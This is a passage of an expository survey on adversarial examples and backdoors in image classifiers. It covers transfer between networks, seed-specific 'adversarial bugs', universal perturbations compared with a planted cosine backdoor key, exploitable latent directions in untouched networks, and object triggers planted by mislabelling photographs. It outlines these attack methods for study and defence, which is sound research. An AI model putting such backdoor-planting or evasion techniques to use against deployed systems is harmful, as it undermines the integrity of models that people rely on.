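$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\mu_7-\mu_3}{\|\mu_7-\mu_3\|_2}.$$

Under certain conditions on the data, the perturbation $\delta$ provably fools every accurate linear classifier, and it can also fool more complex ones. Since $\delta$ contains no weights, a successful perturbation of this kind comes entirely from the data.

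Adversarial examples don't always transfer, however. Tramèr and colleagues also built a version of MNIST on which linear and quadratic classifiers are both vulnerable, but adversarial examples don't transfer between them. Two classifiers can thus learn the same task well from the same data and still be fooled by different perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues tested more directly whether shared features cause transfer. In their relabelling experiment, they trained new networks of five architectures on images perturbed using a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network), with labels that matched only the perturbations. The architectures that scored higher on clean images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally instead.

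The feature account predicts this, because an architecture that readily learns the ResNet-50's fragile features should also be easy to fool by changing them. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only five architectures and some other similarity to the ResNet-50 could improve both scores. Still, the networks could not have done well on clean images if the perturbations contained nothing that predicts the class.

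### Weaknesses of one particular network

Comparing networks with different architectures mixes the effect of the random weights with the effect of the architecture. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separated the two by training five ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with the same method but different random seeds. They attacked one network and measured how much each successful adversarial example changed the average output of the other four.

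They divided this change by the typical difference between the outputs for clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other copies respond as if the image now belonged to the target class, and a score near 0 means that they hardly respond to the perturbation. The table shows how many successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1.

| Limit | Attacked network's accuracy | Successful examples that barely affect the other copies |
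|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, nearly every adversarial example the attack finds also affects the other copies. At 1/255, most of the successful ones are specific to the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues call these *adversarial bugs*. A fresh network trained on images designed to be of this kind learned almost nothing. On clean images, it scored 7.8% after training with shifted labels and 11.3% after training with random labels, where guessing gives 10%.

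Bugs still exist at 8/255, despite the results in the last column, because any example within 1/255 of an image is also within 8/255 of it. The attack keeps increasing the loss until it reaches the distance limit, and with a larger limit it mostly ends up changing shared features. This agrees with Nakkiran's finding that a network has both kinds of adversarial example near the same images.

The shared weaknesses alone would be enough to make the network fragile. Crawford and colleagues also ran an attack that followed only the gradients of the four other copies and stopped once it fooled the first network. It needed an average change of 3.3/255, less than half the usual limit. The attack used the first network's answers but not its weights, so it must exploit something all five copies share. That could be the data, the architecture or the training method, but not the random seed.

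Bugs are the closest thing to a backdoor key in these experiments, because both depend on a particular network's weights. But the attacker found bugs using gradients, without knowing any secret. Bugs also depend on how the network was trained. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, while the average change needed to exploit shared features stayed the same. Crawford and colleagues therefore attribute bugs to sharp bends in the loss around an image, which is a non-cryptographic explanation.

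They acknowledge that the two kinds probably form a continuum. A score near 0 may also mean that the first network learned a real pattern in the data that the other four missed.

### One vector for many images

The adversarial examples so far used a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) showed that a single vector, called a *universal perturbation*, can fool a network on most images. This looks much like the cosine backdoor, in which the key holder also adds the same vector to every input. But an attacker can compute a universal perturbation from the network and some sample images, without a secret.

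By the transfer rule, finding a universal perturbation is no sign that a network has a white-box undetectable backdoor.

A simpler explanation is that the network is nearly linear. If its score for each class $j$ is approximately $\langle w_j,x\rangle$, adding a vector $v$ changes that score by about $\langle w_j,v\rangle$ on every image. If $\langle w_j,v\rangle$ is larger for one class than for all the others, a long enough $v$ in that direction moves every image into that class. With ten equally common classes, this changes the network's answer on 90% of images.

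The cosine key behaves differently, and a simple test would show it (the test is not from any of the papers). If $f$ is the network's output before taking the sign, then

$$f(x+k)\approx-f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x+2k)\approx f(x).$$

Adding the same key moves inputs of either class into the other, and adding it twice restores the original answer. A linear score can't do this, because a vector that moves inputs out of one class pushes inputs of the other class deeper into their own, and adding it again pushes them further in the same direction. A universal perturbation that sent most images to one class would therefore fit the linear explanation but not the key. Even a perturbation that behaved like the key would not show that anybody had planted it, since honestly trained narrow cosine networks have such vectors too.

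### Directions in networks that nobody tampered with

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen and colleagues also give experimental evidence for their claim that every trained network already contains directions usable as backdoors. For example, to find a direction from ships to trucks, an attacker fits a linear classifier to the network's internal activations for sample images of both. She then looks for a pattern that moves the activations along this direction when added to an image.

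The researchers tested 16 pairs of classes on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. For each pair, they used one pattern for all images of the source class and counted how often the network classified them as the target class. Their main experiment used networks they had tampered with, but the relevant results here come from trying the same patterns on the untouched versions.

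The pattern's success rate on the untouched networks ranged from 0% to 96%, with a median of about 53% over the 16 pairs. After tampering, it ranged from 85% to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the pattern made the convolutional network classify 33% of ship images as trucks and the transformer classify 91% of car images as trucks. For one pair of blood cell types, the pattern never worked on the untouched transformer.

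The high rates support the claim that directions separating the classes can be exploited in honestly trained networks, though 16 pairs of classes can't establish this for all networks. The low rates don't refute the claim, because Eggen and colleagues optimised the patterns for the tampered networks, and patterns optimised for the untouched ones might do better. For skin lesions, the high rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the untouched networks misclassified about a quarter of the clean images. The patterns may not have been small either, since the optimisation allowed changes of up to 30/255 per colour value, nearly four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

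The feature and linearity accounts predict these results. The direction comes from the data, as it does in the class-mean perturbation of Tramèr and colleagues, but the attacker computes it from the network's activations instead of the raw pixels. In the cosine and ReLU backdoors, by contrast, the trainer picks the secret direction at random, independently of the classes.

The results don't show that cryptography hides anything in the untouched networks. Anyone with the weights and some sample images can look for these directions efficiently. Eggen and colleagues' unproven conjecture about undetectability concerns whether a tester can recognise a tampered network, not why an untouched one is vulnerable.

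### Natural backdoors and natural triggers

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) similarly hypothesizes that "natural backdoors" are widespread in networks trained normally on clean data. It compares them to software vulnerabilities, which usually come from programmers' mistakes, not sabotage. A backdoor here is a weakness that an attacker can exploit through a fixed change to the input. In this sense, a universal perturbation is already a natural backdoor, and the term doesn't imply that the backdoor involves a secret or is hard to find.

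"Natural" can also describe the trigger instead of the network. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large photograph collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for everyday objects that could serve as triggers. They looked for objects that often appear together with many others. Jeans, for example, appear in many Open Images photographs of guitars, motorcycles and skateboards.

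Wenger and colleagues turned these objects into triggers by giving the photographs containing them a wrong label and training networks on the result. The experiment shows that a network will learn to use an ordinary object that predicts the label, which is consistent with the feature account. But because they added the wrong labels deliberately, the experiment is not evidence that networks trained on the photographs with their original labels have such backdoors.
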